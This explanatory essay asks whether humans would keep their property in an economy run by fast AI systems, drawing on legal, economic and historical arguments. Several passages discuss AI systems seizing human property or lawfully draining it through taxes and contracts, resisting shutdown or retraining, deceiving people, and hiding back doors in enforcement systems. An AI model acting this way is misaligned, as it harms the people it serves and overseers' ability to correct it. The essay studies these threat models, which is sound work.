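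### Whether an AI system can own or run a company

As of late 2026, no major legal system appears to let an AI system own property in its own name. Idaho and Utah have passed laws against recognising AI systems as legal persons, and a bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would expressly bar them from owning property or serving as company directors. Hadfield and Koh discuss legal personhood as one way to make AI agents accountable. An agent would need assets in its own name that a court could seize after a judgment. The proposal would require new legislation almost everywhere.

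The law is also fairly clear about who can be a company director. Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, requires every director to be a natural person, meaning a human being. Britain requires at least one human director. In 2014 a Hong Kong investment firm, Deep Knowledge Ventures, announced that it had put an algorithm called VITAL on its board, but the algorithm was not a director under Hong Kong law. The battery company in the scenario would therefore need human directors today, though they could approve everything the AI managers proposed.

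Shawn Bayern, the legal scholar who doubts that agency law fits algorithms, has argued that American law already allows something close to ownership by an AI. His method uses a limited liability company (LLC), whose owners, called members, can write most of its internal rules.

1. A person founds an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. She adopts an operating agreement that commits the company to do whatever a particular AI system decides.
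3. She puts assets into the company and then withdraws, leaving it with no members.

The company would still own the assets, and the AI system would control the company. Many states have adopted a model statute that dissolves an LLC after 90 days without members, but Bayern argues that the operating agreement can override this rule. Two LLCs could also each become the sole member of the other, so that both had a member and no human owned either.

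Matthew Scherer, who thinks agency law can already accommodate AI systems, believes that Bayern misreads the statutes and that courts would not accept the result. His objection seems strong, since legislators almost certainly didn't intend LLCs to work this way, and judges can take that into account. American banks also pose a practical obstacle, because they generally have to identify a human who controls a company before they open its first account.

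An AI system could also use a charity, instead of an ownerless LLC, to control assets that no human owns. A charity has directors but no shareholders. Three friends could found one, fund it, tell an AI system to do as much good as possible with the money, and sign whatever the system proposed. Humans would hold every office the law requires. Even if Bayern is wrong about the 90-day rule, his ownerless LLC would give the AI system plenty of time. Ninety days at s = 1,000 is about 246 machine years, so the system could spend the company's money long before the company dissolved.

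## Whether AI minds would go on honouring human property

The battery company's shareholder holds her shares as entries in a database, and her bank balance and the title to her house are database entries too. These entries have value only because a state would act against anyone who ignored them. To do that, its officials must be able to notice the violation, have enough force to reverse it, and be willing to use that force on her behalf.

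Today those officials are people, and most of them own houses or have pensions. In the scenario, AI systems do this work as well. If some of them deleted the shareholder's entry, she would have to report it to AI police and argue her case before an AI judge. If they turned her away, she could neither go on strike nor fight. In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz endorses a similar criticism by the AI researcher Jan Kulveit. As the human share of capital and of useful force falls towards zero, people can no longer make effective threats, and they lose control of the state too.

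Mowshowitz complains that economic forecasts skip this problem. He is responding to *Capital in the 22nd Century*, in which Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel argue that once AI does all the work, wealth will go increasingly to whoever invests best, until some people own galaxies. He agrees that this follows from their premises, but lists several that they leave unstated. People must remain the main owners of capital, invest sensibly even though other minds far surpass theirs, and have their claims respected indefinitely at any scale. He finds the last premise especially odd in an essay that proposes heavy taxes on wealth, which he calls the "nice" way of not respecting property.

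The complaint is fair, because a model that assumes property is secure can't show that it will be. But the complaint doesn't show that AI systems would *expropriate* human owners, which means taking their property without adequate compensation, by force, law or taxation. People often leave defenceless owners alone, and some of their reasons might apply to AI systems.

### Why the young don't rob the retired

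Retired people own a great deal, do little paid work and would lose a fight with the young. In a passage from his book that Econlib quotes, Hanson gives two reasons why the young don't kill them and take everything. Doing so would threaten the legal, financial and political systems that everyone relies on, and the young have many social ties to the old. Hanson hopes that ems would spare ordinary humans for the same reasons, if the two groups shared those systems and kept some ties. He wrote in *Retiring Humans* that after he gave a talk to about 70 retired people, many still thought only empathy protected them.

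In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), Hanson compares living among far more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. A retiree with few skills to sell mostly needs the locals to be law-abiding enough to respect her property, and their values matter much less to her.

A young worker who votes to seize pensions will want one in forty years, but an em will never become a biological human. Hanson concedes this, but points out that retired ems would be vulnerable in similar ways. His hope therefore depends on working ems seeing a threat to retired humans as a threat to retired ems. This reasoning is harder to extend to AI systems that are switched off instead of retiring.

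### The fear of being next

Guive Assadi develops the argument in more detail in *The case for AI property rights*. He is chief of staff at Mechanize, which sells training environments to AI laboratories. He proposes that AI systems with lasting goals should be able to earn wages and own property, which would give them something to lose if they wrecked the legal system. His argument has roughly five premises.

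1. AI systems own property, or depend on others that do.
2. Their property rests on the same laws and institutions as human property.
3. If AI systems took all human property, each would have more reason to fear being next, and others would work and invest less.
4. Each would lose more from this than it gained from its share of the takings.
5. No single AI system or perfectly united group can do without all the others.

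Assadi illustrates the third and fourth premises with Alaska, where property outside federal ownership is worth about $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the US Constitution to strip Alaskans of all their rights, and they would easily win a war against Alaska. He thinks they refrain mainly because doing so would destroy trust in property everywhere. The trillion would come to only about $3,000 for each American outside Alaska, so even a small fear of being next would outweigh that gain.

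Assadi's historical evidence is war communism. Between 1918 and 1921 the Bolsheviks nationalised industry without compensation, requisitioned crops and suppressed private trade. He said in episode 48 of the podcast AXRP that industrial output fell by 80 per cent, the grain harvest by 40 per cent and urban wages by about two-thirds, while Moscow and Petrograd lost almost 60 per cent of their people. Alec Nove's economic history of the Soviet Union gives similar figures for output. It puts the fall between 1913 and 1921 at 79 per cent for large-scale industry, 69 per cent for all industry and 40 per cent for agriculture.

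But 1913 was the last full year of peace, and a world war, a civil war and a blockade did much of the damage. The Bolsheviks also took property from a very large part of the population, so their failure is weaker evidence about what happens when a majority robs one clearly marked group and leaves everyone else alone.

A simple model shows how much fear the fourth premise requires. Suppose people own a fraction h of all wealth, and AI systems seize it and divide it in proportion to what they already own. Each AI system's wealth is multiplied by 1/(1 − h). If the seizure also raises its chance of later losing everything by q, it gains on average only if

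(1 − q)/(1 − h) > 1, or q < h.

When people own 90 per cent of everything, AI systems gain from robbing them unless doing so makes each system at least 90 per cent likely to be robbed next. When people own one per cent, a two per cent chance of being next is enough to deter the robbery. The model leaves out the cost of fighting, the loss of output and any dislike of risk, all of which would make robbery less attractive. The model suggests that human property is in most danger early on, when people still own nearly everything but have stopped being useful. A small gang of AI systems could gain at any stage, because it would keep everything it took but share the risk of being robbed next with all the other systems. The others would then have a reason to stop the gang, and Assadi suggests that AI systems might police each other in this way.

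The fifth premise fails if one AI system rapidly overtakes the rest of the world. Assadi gives a 5 to 10 per cent chance to the kind of rapid software improvement that could cause this. He also doubts that many different AI systems could act as one, because even perfectly rational parties may hide what they know and be unable to guarantee what they will do later. They might jointly build a "treaty bot", an AI system that enforces their agreement, but one party could hide a back door in it that the others lacked the skill to find.

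Assadi's proposal would also reward companies for building AI systems that willingly hand over their wages. Daniel Filan, who interviewed him for AXRP, objected that anyone who could build such systems wouldn't need property rights for protection. Assadi answered that the first AI systems might be easy to align with human wishes, but the values of later ones could drift. By then, people would need a legal system to protect them. He put the risk of extinction or human slavery at roughly 5 to 10 per cent even if the world followed his advice, and thought it might be twice as high otherwise.

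### Whether a seizure would stop at humans

Filan mainly objected that AI systems could refuse to honour the property of beings that never produce anything. Property rights are useful because they encourage owners to work and invest, but humans in this scenario would do no useful work. Filan could easily imagine himself in an Alaskan's position, but a productive AI system would have no such symmetry with a human.

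Assadi replied by imagining three types of AI system, A, B and C, each more capable than the last. Type A does useful work now, but one day B and C will do all of it better. A will then be in the same position as humans, with savings but no job. If AI systems establish a rule that they can rob anyone who isn't useful, A could then be robbed too. Filan wondered whether improvement might eventually stop, leaving the best AI systems at no risk of being replaced. Assadi thought that even then, changes in fashion or in how companies are organised could make some types obsolete.

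Filan then supposed that a type of AI that can never become obsolete does 60 per cent of the work, weaker AI systems do 40 per cent and humans do none. Assadi answered that the weaker systems might strike or demand higher pay if the stronger ones robbed humans. But the stronger systems could take the weaker ones' computers and run more copies of themselves, which, as Filan pointed out, the conquerors of Alaska couldn't do. Assadi replied that computers are easier to wreck than land, so the weaker systems could threaten to destroy them. The economy might also always need small, cheap AI systems for repetitive jobs, and then the stronger systems would have to replace the ones they conquered.

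These replies depend on old AI systems keeping their savings and still fearing obsolescence. An AI system that expects regular upgrades might not mind a rule that allowed robbing the obsolete. Assadi asked why people couldn't be upgraded too, but Filan thought designers could make AI systems easy to upgrade, while evolution did not make brains that way. AI systems could also choose a narrower rule that allowed them to rob humans but never an obsolete AI system, so that the rule could never be used against any of them.

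Assadi thinks AI systems are unlikely to choose the line between humans and AI just because it exists. Most natural divisions between groups never lead to war, and future conflicts might set one mixed group of humans and AI systems against another. But he argues that denying AI systems all rights would make the line more prominent, and slave revolts have led to indiscriminate massacres of free people.

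Some historical seizures of property stopped at their intended victims. Between 1536 and 1540 Henry VIII closed some 800 English religious houses and took their land. Other landowners didn't stop farming for fear of being next. Many bought the land from him, which gave them a reason to defend the seizure. When Mary I restored Catholicism in the 1550s, she let the new owners keep the land.

The Cherokees are a harder case for Assadi because they had adopted many of the institutions of the people who robbed them. Thomas Jefferson wanted Native Americans to take up modern farming so that they would need less land and give up the rest. The Cherokees did this and formed a government similar to that of the United States, but Andrew Jackson's administration broke the treaties and removed them. Assadi argues that this was bad policy even on selfish grounds, because it taught other tribes not to trust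 American promises. But settlers still trusted their own land titles. The Cherokees had also won a Supreme Court case against Georgia in 1832, but the ruling did not protect them because officials were unwilling to enforce it, and soldiers removed them in 1838.

Assadi thinks conquered peoples usually keep more than these examples suggest. The Aztec royal family became Spanish nobility, and some Indian princes kept their lands throughout British rule. Tasmania is the clearest case he knows of total expropriation that benefited the takers. Rising seas had cut off the island about 12,000 years ago, and some anthropologists think its people then lost much of their technology, though others dispute this. In the early nineteenth century, British settlers killed many Aboriginal Tasmanians and took the island. The colony moved the survivors to a settlement on the smaller Flinders Island, where most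 of them died.

He gives three reasons why this was unusual: the gap in technology was enormous, the two peoples had never shared a legal system, and the Tasmanians had no authorities to negotiate with. The last reason is doubtful. The Tasmanians could negotiate, but nobody could make the colony keep its promises. From 1830 George Augustus Robinson travelled through Tasmania for the colonial government and persuaded survivors to come with him. The historian Henry Reynolds argues that they believed they had made a treaty.

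Filan expects the gap between humans and AI systems to become that wide eventually. Assadi agrees, but thinks the two will have shared a system of property for a long time by then. He points out that an ice-cream seller on a beach couldn't understand Amazon's software or corporate structure, yet Amazon doesn't take the seller's property. This shows that a wide gap in sophistication needn't lead to robbery when both sides live under the same law. But human judges and police enforce the law that protects the seller, and they understand Amazon well enough to restrain it.

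### Peace through trade

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, the lawyer Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein also want AI systems to own property and make contracts, but for a different reason. They argue that under present law, people and advanced AI systems would be in a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would prefer peace. A company would have good reason to shut down or retrain an AI system whose goals only partly matched its own, and the system would have good reason to resist, which would make people more eager to stop it.

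Humans and AIs couldn't secure peace by signing a treaty, because if either side broke it, nobody would be left to enforce it. But they could make small, enforceable deals, such as trading computing power for a cure for a disease. Each deal would make both sides better off, and the prospect of many more would make peace worth more to them than victory. *Consider granting AIs freedom* makes the related argument that legal rights would give AI systems less reason to deceive people.

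This kind of peace requires humans to have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein think they will for longer than many expect. People might remain better at some tasks. Even if AI systems were better at everything, they might hire people for less valuable work to free their own time for more valuable work. Economists call this principle *comparative advantage*. The principle still holds for an AI system that can copy itself, but such a system can also free its time by starting another copy, so it would pay a person no more than the copy costs.

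Suppose trade with human workers is worth $1 billion a year to AI systems, and they value a steady yearly gain at 20 times its size. The trade is then worth $20 billion in total. If people own $100 trillion of property, losing their labour would do little to deter AI systems from taking that property. The losses AI systems would suffer in a war might still deter them, but those losses would shrink as people became weaker.

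Assadi's argument allows for humans who live entirely off what they own and have nothing to sell, so the arrangement he describes could still protect people after trade no longer does. But both proposals give AI systems property, and Mowshowitz thinks AI systems that can own capital will end up with all of it even if nobody takes anything from people. He also thinks an economy that depends on AI systems could hardly function if they couldn't own property.

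### Lawful ways to lose property

Assadi's argument is mainly about total expropriation and gives less reason to rule out partial losses. When Filan raised Jefferson's policy, which Assadi calls a "semi-coerced sale" of most of the tribes' land, Assadi said it was economically rational, though he wasn't claiming it was just. AI systems could likewise use taxes and contracts to take much of what people own.

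Suppose a woman owns a field that rents for $10,000 a year. A buyer who wants a 5 per cent return will pay $200,000 for it. If the government taxes the rent at 90 per cent, she still has the deed, but she keeps only $1,000 a year and the field is worth $20,000. The tax law needn't mention humans, and AI systems that own computers but little land would have no reason to fear the precedent.

If AI systems had the vote, they could pass such a law themselves, since they could easily outnumber people. Without the vote, they could still lobby, draft bills and advise human legislators. Mowshowitz quotes the investor Paul Graham's fear that the rich will tilt elections, pay bribes and buy news media, and also doubts that human voters would keep real power once they provided neither wealth nor soldiers. If voters did keep it, they could use taxes in their own favour, and he thinks a very small tax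 would then support every living person in great comfort.

A contract can transfer property whether the owner or someone else signs it. In 1835 a small group of Cherokees signed away all their nation's land east of the Mississippi for $5 million, although the nation's government opposed the deal. The US Senate ratified it by a single vote. An AI manager could offer the battery shareholder a less drastic contract, with an annual fee of 3 per cent of her holding. After 30 years she would have about 40 per cent of what she would have had without the fee. She might sign because her legal adviser, another AI system, recommended it.

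American states already take custody of bank accounts and shares whose owners have been inactive, typically for three to five years, though the owners can claim the value back. If lawmakers counted those years in machine time at s = 1,000, a three-year period would end after about 26 hours.

### A small risk at machine speed

Caplan's main argument against Hanson's hope was about speed. He wrote on Econlib that even if each generation of ems had only a 0.5 per cent chance of expropriating humanity, the chance per human year would be around 40 per cent. Hanson replied in the same exchange (Econlib, 2016) that he had offered a "reasonable hope" and could say little about what would follow the em era. Caplan said he wasn't asking for guarantees. His reasoning implied that ems would probably wipe people out about a year into the em era, and he asked what was wrong with the argument.

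The 40 per cent figure implies about 100 generations per calendar year, each lasting only ten machine years at s = 1,000. Generations of 25 machine years would bring the risk down to 18 per cent. If a generation means a full em career, which Hanson told Klein might last a subjective century, the risk is about 5 per cent. Even at 5 per cent a year, human property would have only about an even chance of surviving 14 years.

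Using years instead of generations makes the argument easier to examine. If the chance of expropriation is p per year, the chance that human property survives for n years is

(1 − p)^n.

A risk of 0.1 per cent a year means one expropriation every thousand years, on average. England's last wholesale change of landowners followed the Norman Conquest of 1066, about 960 years ago, and many countries have a far worse record. If the risk is 0.1 per cent per calendar year, human property has a 99 per cent chance of surviving for ten years. If it is 0.1 per cent per machine year at s = 1,000, the chance of surviving for one calendar year is only 37 per cent. For a 90 per cent chance of lasting 50 calendar years at that speed, the risk would have to be about one in 475,000 per machine year.

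The calculation assumes that the yearly risk is known and constant. Suppose it is equally likely to be one in a thousand or one in a million per machine year, depending on what sort of society AI systems form. The chance that human property survives for ten calendar years is then about 50 per cent, because it would almost certainly survive in the safer society and be lost in the other. If it survived the first calendar year, the chance that people were in the safer society would rise from 50 to 73 per cent. Caplan, by contrast, argues in *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em* that the risk would probably rise as ems developed a separate identity and social network within a few of their generations.

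Caplan doesn't expect this to happen, because he thinks people would choose docile, robot-like minds to copy, and such minds would leave humans in charge. His argument is about human-like minds with human-like group loyalties. For AI systems not copied from a brain, the risk depends on the goals training gave them.

The number of AI systems could matter as well as their speed. Filan worried that each might have a 0.5 per cent chance of attempting some expropriation, and that once one had done it, the others would have less reason to hold back. With a thousand independent AI systems, the chance of at least one attempt would be over 99 per cent. Assadi found this "somewhat concerning". An attempt might fail, especially if other AI systems police it. Copies of one system also wouldn't choose independently, so this calculation wouldn't apply to them, but if one copy decided to try, many others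 might do the same at once.

### Which clock the risk runs on

Caplan's calculation applies in full only if every cause of expropriation speeds up with thought. Discussion, persuasion and the formation of alliances would run mostly on machine time. Factories, weapons and troop movements would stay closer to calendar time. If planning takes M machine years and physical preparation takes C calendar years, the whole project takes

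M/s + C

calendar years. With M = 50 and C = 2, a project that would take 52 years at human speed takes just over two years at s = 1,000. It is about 25 times as fast, rather than 1,000 times.

Other causes of upheaval, such as new technology and sudden changes in who is rich, depend on how fast the economy changes. If output doubles every month instead of every 15 years, a calendar year contains as much growth as 180 years at today's pace. The table applies the same 0.1 per cent risk to each measure of time.

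| The risk is 0.1% for each | Chance that human property survives 1 calendar year | 10 calendar years |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | 99.9% | 99% |
| Year's worth of growth at today's pace | 84% | 17% |
| Machine year at s = 1,000 | 37% | Less than 0.01% |

Different kinds of property probably belong on different rows. AI systems that control a share register could change it in a moment. They could change the title to a house just as quickly, but they would still need a physical way to remove the family. The battery shareholder's shares may therefore be at more risk than her home, unless the same AI systems already control robots that could evict her.

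Historians could test whether expropriation becomes more frequent as politics speeds up. If its frequency depends on how fast people deliberate, wholesale seizures should have become more common per calendar year as the telegraph, railways and radio let people organise faster. The twentieth century had many, including those in Russia, China and Cuba, but communist ideology spread in the same period, so a study would have to separate its effect from that of faster organisation.

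Researchers could test the question more directly by putting AI agents in a simulated economy with a class of owners who never work, then varying how many rounds of discussion the agents have between physical moves. If seizures of the owners' property increased in proportion to the rounds of discussion, the risk would depend on how long the agents had to deliberate in machine time rather than on calendar time. The same experiment could test Assadi's third premise. After some agents had robbed the idle owners, researchers could measure whether the other agents invested less or spent more on guarding what they had. If their behaviour didn't change, fear of being next would be a weak protection for human property.

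## Saving, interest and the human share of wealth

The battery shareholder could end up with a negligible share of the world's wealth even if her property is perfectly secure, because other owners may save more than she does or earn higher returns.

### How patience can decide who owns everything

In *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928), the Cambridge mathematician and philosopher Frank Ramsey asked how much of its income a nation should save. He first gave later enjoyment the same weight as earlier enjoyment, because he thought it "ethically indefensible" to do otherwise. On his illustrative figures, a family earning £500 a year should save about £300. He then allowed for *time preference*, the rate at which someone values later consumption less than earlier consumption.

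The modern version of his result is the Ramsey rule, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2019) derives:

g = (r − d)/σ.

Here g is the growth rate of a person's consumption, r is the return on her savings, d is her rate of time preference, and σ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as she gets richer. If she puts off spending a dollar for a year, she can spend 1 + r dollars instead. She keeps saving until she expects to be so much richer later that the return is no longer worth the wait.

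The simplest case is *log utility*, where σ = 1 and a 10 per cent rise in consumption is worth the same to her however rich she is. If she lives entirely on her property, she spends a fraction d of her wealth each year, and her wealth grows at the rate r − d. With $1 million, a return r of 5 per cent and a discount rate d of 1 per cent, she spends about $10,000 in the first year and her wealth grows by about 4 per cent.

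Small differences in d have large effects. In their work on climate change, the economists William Nordhaus and Nicholas Stern both used log utility, but Nordhaus set d at 3 per cent and Stern at 0.1 per cent. At a 5 per cent return, Nordhaus's figure implies saving 40 per cent of income and Stern's implies saving 98 per cent.

If two families start with equal fortunes and earn the same return, their relative wealth depends only on their discount rates. Suppose one discounts at 1 per cent a year and the other at 3 per cent. After a century, the more patient family has 7.4 times as much as the other, or 88 per cent of their combined wealth, whether the return is 5 per cent or 500 per cent.

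On the last page of his paper, Ramsey wrote that if families lasted forever and differed in patience, society would divide into the thrifty, who had everything they could enjoy, and the improvident, who had barely enough to live on. Becker (1980), in *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium*, reached a similar result for households that cannot borrow against their future wages. In the long run, the most patient household owns all the capital and the others live on their wages.

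This happens because returns fall as capital accumulates. Once the interest rate drops below a household's discount rate, the household spends more than its interest and uses up its savings. The rate stops falling when it equals the discount rate of the most patient household. The model assumes that households last forever, keep the same discount rate however rich they become, and all earn the same return. It also leaves out taxes, wars and luck. Even with these simplifications, later economists found that wealth doesn't always settle into this pattern when households make decisions at fixed intervals, though it does in a version where time runs continuously.

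An economy run by AI systems would differ from Becker's in two ways. Households without capital would have little or no wage income, and the interest rate might not fall, since machines could build more machines without running short of workers. If the rate stayed above everyone's discount rate, even impatient households would keep getting richer, although their share of total wealth would shrink towards zero.

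### What speed does to patience

A mind that experiences s machine years per calendar year and discounts at rate d per machine year discounts at s × d per calendar year. This higher rate could give human owners a large advantage.

As an illustration, Hanson's figures on The Jim Rutt Show were a typical speed of s = 1,000 and an economy that doubles every month. Suppose that wealth also doubles every month if its owner spends nothing, which is a continuous return of 12 × ln 2, or about 830 per cent a year. Suppose too that everyone has log utility, discounts at 1 per cent per year of their own thinking, and lives only on property.

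| Speed factor of the owner | Discount rate per calendar year | Wealth after one calendar year, starting from 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (a human) | 0.01 | 4,055 |
| 100 | 1 | 1,507 |
| 500 | 5 | 28 |
| 832 | 8.32 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.19 |

The human's wealth grows almost as fast as it would if she spent nothing, which would multiply it by 4,096. The mind at s = 1,000 loses four-fifths of its wealth in the same year, because its savings earn only 0.83 per cent per machine year and it discounts at 1 per cent. The two rates are equal at a speed of about 830. Above that speed, a mind is in the position Ramsey described when he considered an interest rate below the discount rate. It uses up its capital and borrows as much as anyone will lend it.

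In this illustration, people stay rich because they think slowly. They might even lend to the machines, if they could judge which of these faster borrowers were likely to repay. However, there are several reasons not to rely on this outcome.

The Ramsey rule links the growth rate to the owners' patience. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish apply it to growth driven by AI and write it as an equation for the interest rate, which in the notation here is r = d + σg. For minds at s = 1,000 to increase their consumption in step with an economy that doubles monthly, the return would have to be 10 + 8.3 = 18.3 a year. If technology offered only 8.3 and such minds owned most of the economy, they would consume its capital instead of doubling it. So if the economy doubles every month, patient owners, who could be humans or machines, must hold most of the capital.

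An AI's time preference may not depend entirely on how fast it thinks either. People discount the future partly because they might die or their plans might fail before it arrives. If an AI system's main risks were wars, power cuts and changes in the law, some of those risks would build up with calendar time, however fast the system thought. A fast mind would then be more patient per calendar year than the table suggests.

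A mind that discounts only the time it experiences could also switch itself off. If it slept for a calendar year, it would wake up 4,096 times richer without experiencing any wait. A machine could therefore easily copy the patience that slowness gives a human, who can't switch herself off.

### AI systems that save everything

AI systems might have no time preference. Ramsey attributed human time preference to "weakness of the imagination", and evolution may also have contributed to it, but developers don't have to train it into AI systems. An AI system with a goal a thousand years away might save nearly everything it earned.

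Even if most AI systems were impatient, those that saved would soon hold most AI wealth. Suppose that AI systems at s = 1,000 discount as in the table, except for a few that spend nothing and together begin with one-millionth of all AI wealth. Each calendar year, their wealth grows by a factor of about 22,000 relative to the others'. After about 17 months, they own more than half of AI wealth. The average AI system's patience at the start is therefore a poor predictor of who will own that wealth a few years later.

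AI systems could also earn wages, if the law let them keep any, and those that saved them could build up capital from nothing. The human shareholder has no wages to save, so her share of wealth cannot rise unless she gets better returns than the savers or receives gifts or public money.

If she spends 1 per cent of her wealth each year and an AI system spends nothing, her wealth relative to the AI system's halves every ln 2/0.01 = 69 calendar years. That is most of a human lifetime, but at s = 1,000 it is 69,000 machine years. As with the two families, the rate of return does not affect the halving time.

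She could slow this decline by spending a fixed amount instead of a fixed share of her wealth. Suppose she starts with $1 million and spends $100,000 a year. If wealth doubles monthly, her share of the economy ends up permanently about 1.2 per cent smaller than if she had spent nothing, because her wealth soon dwarfs her spending. At a continuous return of 5 per cent, the same spending would bankrupt her in about 14 years. Rapid growth therefore makes it easier to keep a share of the economy, provided that the amount she wants to spend grows more slowly than her wealth. Log utility implies that the two grow at the same rate, which seems doubtful once 1 per cent of her wealth is more than she could find a use for.

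### What leaks to the managers

The agency rents that managers earn are harder to avoid by living modestly. They may grow with the return itself. If the managers keep 5 per cent of the return, the owner's wealth grows at 0.95r instead of r. Compared with the wealth of an owner who pays no rent, hers halves after

ln 2/(0.05r)

years. The table applies this to two rates of return and compares it with other losses of the same general size.

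| What reduces the owner's relative holding | Years to halve if wealth doubles monthly | Years to halve at a continuous return of 5% |
|---|---|---|
| She spends 1% of her wealth a year | 69 | 69 |
| Managers keep 1% of the return | 8.3 | 1,386 |
| Managers keep 5% of the return | 1.7 | 277 |

A 5 per cent rent halves her relative holding after wealth has doubled 20 times, at either rate of return. Twenty doublings take 277 years at a 5 per cent return, but only 20 months if wealth doubles every month. An owner in a fast economy should therefore prefer a fixed fee on her holding. A fee of 1 per cent per calendar year would cost her no more than spending 1 per cent herself. She would need to check that the contract specifies calendar years, because 1 per cent per machine year at s = 1,000 would take her wealth faster than it could grow.

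If the managers spend their rents, people become less rich than they could have been, but the managers don't become rival owners. If they save everything, including the interest on earlier rents, the human share of all wealth falls from 100 per cent to 50 per cent after 20 doublings and 25 per cent after 40.

People could avoid this only by capturing everything their capital earned, which is difficult in a changing economy. To charge a business the highest rent it could pay for a machine, an owner has to know what the business can do with it. Landlords in farming societies came close to charging the most they could, because everyone knew roughly what a field would yield and tenants had few other places to go. This changed with factories, because manufacturers knew much better than their landlords how much a site was worth to the business. AI systems that run new kinds of business would likewise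 know much more than their human owners about what the capital was worth.

Output can double only so many times. If energy use rose in proportion to output, about 44 doublings from today's level would use all the Sun's power. At one doubling a month, that would take less than four years. With a 5 per cent leak, people would still own about 22 per cent of everything at that point. Better technology could allow more doublings with the same energy, but moderate rents alone needn't reduce people to a negligible share before growth slows.

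### Which investors end up with the most

Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, apply a related argument to inequality among people. The economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that wealth tends to concentrate because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was probably wrong about the past, because while production still needed workers, each extra machine per worker added less output than the one before, so accumulation lowered interest rates and raised wages. If machines no longer need workers, this correction disappears and his argument holds.

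If everyone saved the same fraction, earned the same return, paid the same tax rate and had the same luck, inequality would stop growing, though at a very high level. Trammell and Patel suggest a Gini coefficient for income of perhaps 0.95, where 0 means everyone has the same income and 1 means one person has all of it. The highest national figure on record is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014. About a quarter of Americans have no net wealth. Housing makes up about half of what the poorer half own, and it contributes little to an automated economy.

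Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* considers the argument that equally good AI advisers would give everyone the same return and so freeze the distribution of wealth. Trammell and Patel expect the rich to keep some advantage because they can afford more advice and can buy into private companies while those companies are growing fastest. Private firms' share of corporate capital in the United States has risen from 8 per cent in 2000 to 19 per cent today. Trammell and Patel acknowledge that AI could make such investments easier to value and to share among small investors, so this advantage might shrink.

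Risk matters as well as patience. Suppose an investor can repeatedly make a bet that turns each dollar staked into $3 or nothing, with equal chances. Staking everything each time gives the highest average result, but after ten rounds she has a 1,023 in 1,024 chance of being broke. If she stakes half her wealth each time, it doubles when she wins and halves when she loses, so equal numbers of wins and losses leave it unchanged. If she stakes a quarter, 50 wins and 50 losses multiply her wealth by about 360. The *Kelly rule* is to choose the stake that maximises the expected logarithm of wealth, which here is a quarter.

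Trammell and Patel point out that if everyone saves at the same rate and has the same opportunities, investors who roughly follow the Kelly rule will almost certainly own nearly everything in the long run. If saving rates and opportunities differ, they expect wealth to go to those who start out richest, save the most, invest this way and can commit themselves and their heirs to doing the same. A single generation that overspends could lose its family's position for good, because nobody could work their way back up.

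A family could protect its share of wealth with a trust that limits what each generation may spend. But a trust strict enough to keep pace with the best savers would leave its human beneficiaries with very little say over their wealth.

Trammell and Patel treat AI systems as property that people own and pass on, a premise that Mowshowitz disputes. But none of the qualities they list is specific to humans, and they mention that AI agents may be much better than people at committing to a policy. If AI systems could also own capital, the same reasoning would favour AI investors that needed little to live on and never splurged. Human owners would have one real advantage in starting with nearly all the wealth.

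### When the valuable assets change

Before the Industrial Revolution, Europe's landed aristocracies held most of the capital and controlled the governments of most countries. Over the next one or two centuries, industrialists who had often started with very little overtook them, in many places without a revolution or any seizure of land. This happened even though industry needed huge investments in canals, mines, railways and factories, which should have favoured people who were already rich.

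The landowners mostly owned the wrong kind of capital. The return on a factory could far exceed the return on a field, and a successful manufacturer could pay for his second factory out of the profits of his first, without selling shares to landowners. People with capital today might fall behind in the same way if the most valuable assets of an AI economy hardly exist yet.

Owning a little of everything is an obvious answer, but no fund quite offers this today, because an index fund holds only companies that have already listed their shares. Eighteenth-century landowners had no such fund either, though one who had put part of his fortune into every new industry would have done well. If AI systems founded companies that could pay for their own growth, human investors might never get the chance to buy in.

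Some old landowners prospered as Britain industrialized, so this history doesn't show that old owners must lose. The Duke of Bridgewater built a canal in the 1760s to carry coal from his mines to Manchester and made a fortune. The Grosvenor family still owns much of Mayfair and Belgravia, which were once fields and now have some of the most expensive streets in the world. The decline of the aristocracy also had causes besides industry, including cheap American grain, death duties and two world wars. The precedent best supports a narrower conclusion, that owners who are slow to sell risk losing their wealth.

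Being slow to switch investments could be very expensive in an economy that runs at machine speed. Suppose the shareholder owns an asset that doubles in value every year, and a new one appears that doubles every month. If she switches at once, her wealth grows eightfold in three months. If she takes three months to switch, it grows by only 19 per cent, which leaves her with about 15 per cent of what a prompt switch would have given. She never makes up the difference, because her wealth then grows no faster than everyone else's. Three such delays would leave her with about 0.3 per cent of what prompt switching would have given, whereas one-day delays would cost her only about 2 per cent each.

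In a well-functioning market, she would lose little by waiting three months to switch. Other investors would bid up the price of the new asset as soon as they understood it, until it offered buyers no better return than the old one, so the gain would go to whoever already owned it. The calculation fits best where prices can't adjust this way, as when a private company takes money only from investors it knows. She could also let an AI adviser switch for her, but it might charge more than the service costs to provide, and it would have to act in her interest.

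### When a small share is enough

A small share of a vast economy can still be a fortune. Suppose the shareholder has $1,000 and pays the 5 per cent rent while wealth doubles monthly. After 20 months, she has about $524 million, half as much as an owner who paid no rent. Astral Codex Ten gives an example that starts with no property. If returns were 1,000-fold a year, someone who invested half of a $50,000 basic income would have $25 million after a year.

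This is a strong reply to anyone who worries mainly about poverty. If a person wants wealth only to consume things that machines can make more of, the size of her share matters little, although it is not obvious what counts as consuming.

The reply is weaker when she wants something nobody can make more of. Trammell and Patel give the example of quadrillionaires bidding up the price of the world's most beautiful beach. If the price rises in proportion to everyone's total wealth, it goes up about a million-fold in those 20 months, while her own wealth grows 524,000-fold. She can then buy half as much beach as before, but 524,000 times as many batteries. Astral Codex Ten expects prestige goods such as land on Earth and authentic old objects to behave like this, and doubts that unequal ownership of them is an especially harmful kind of inequality.

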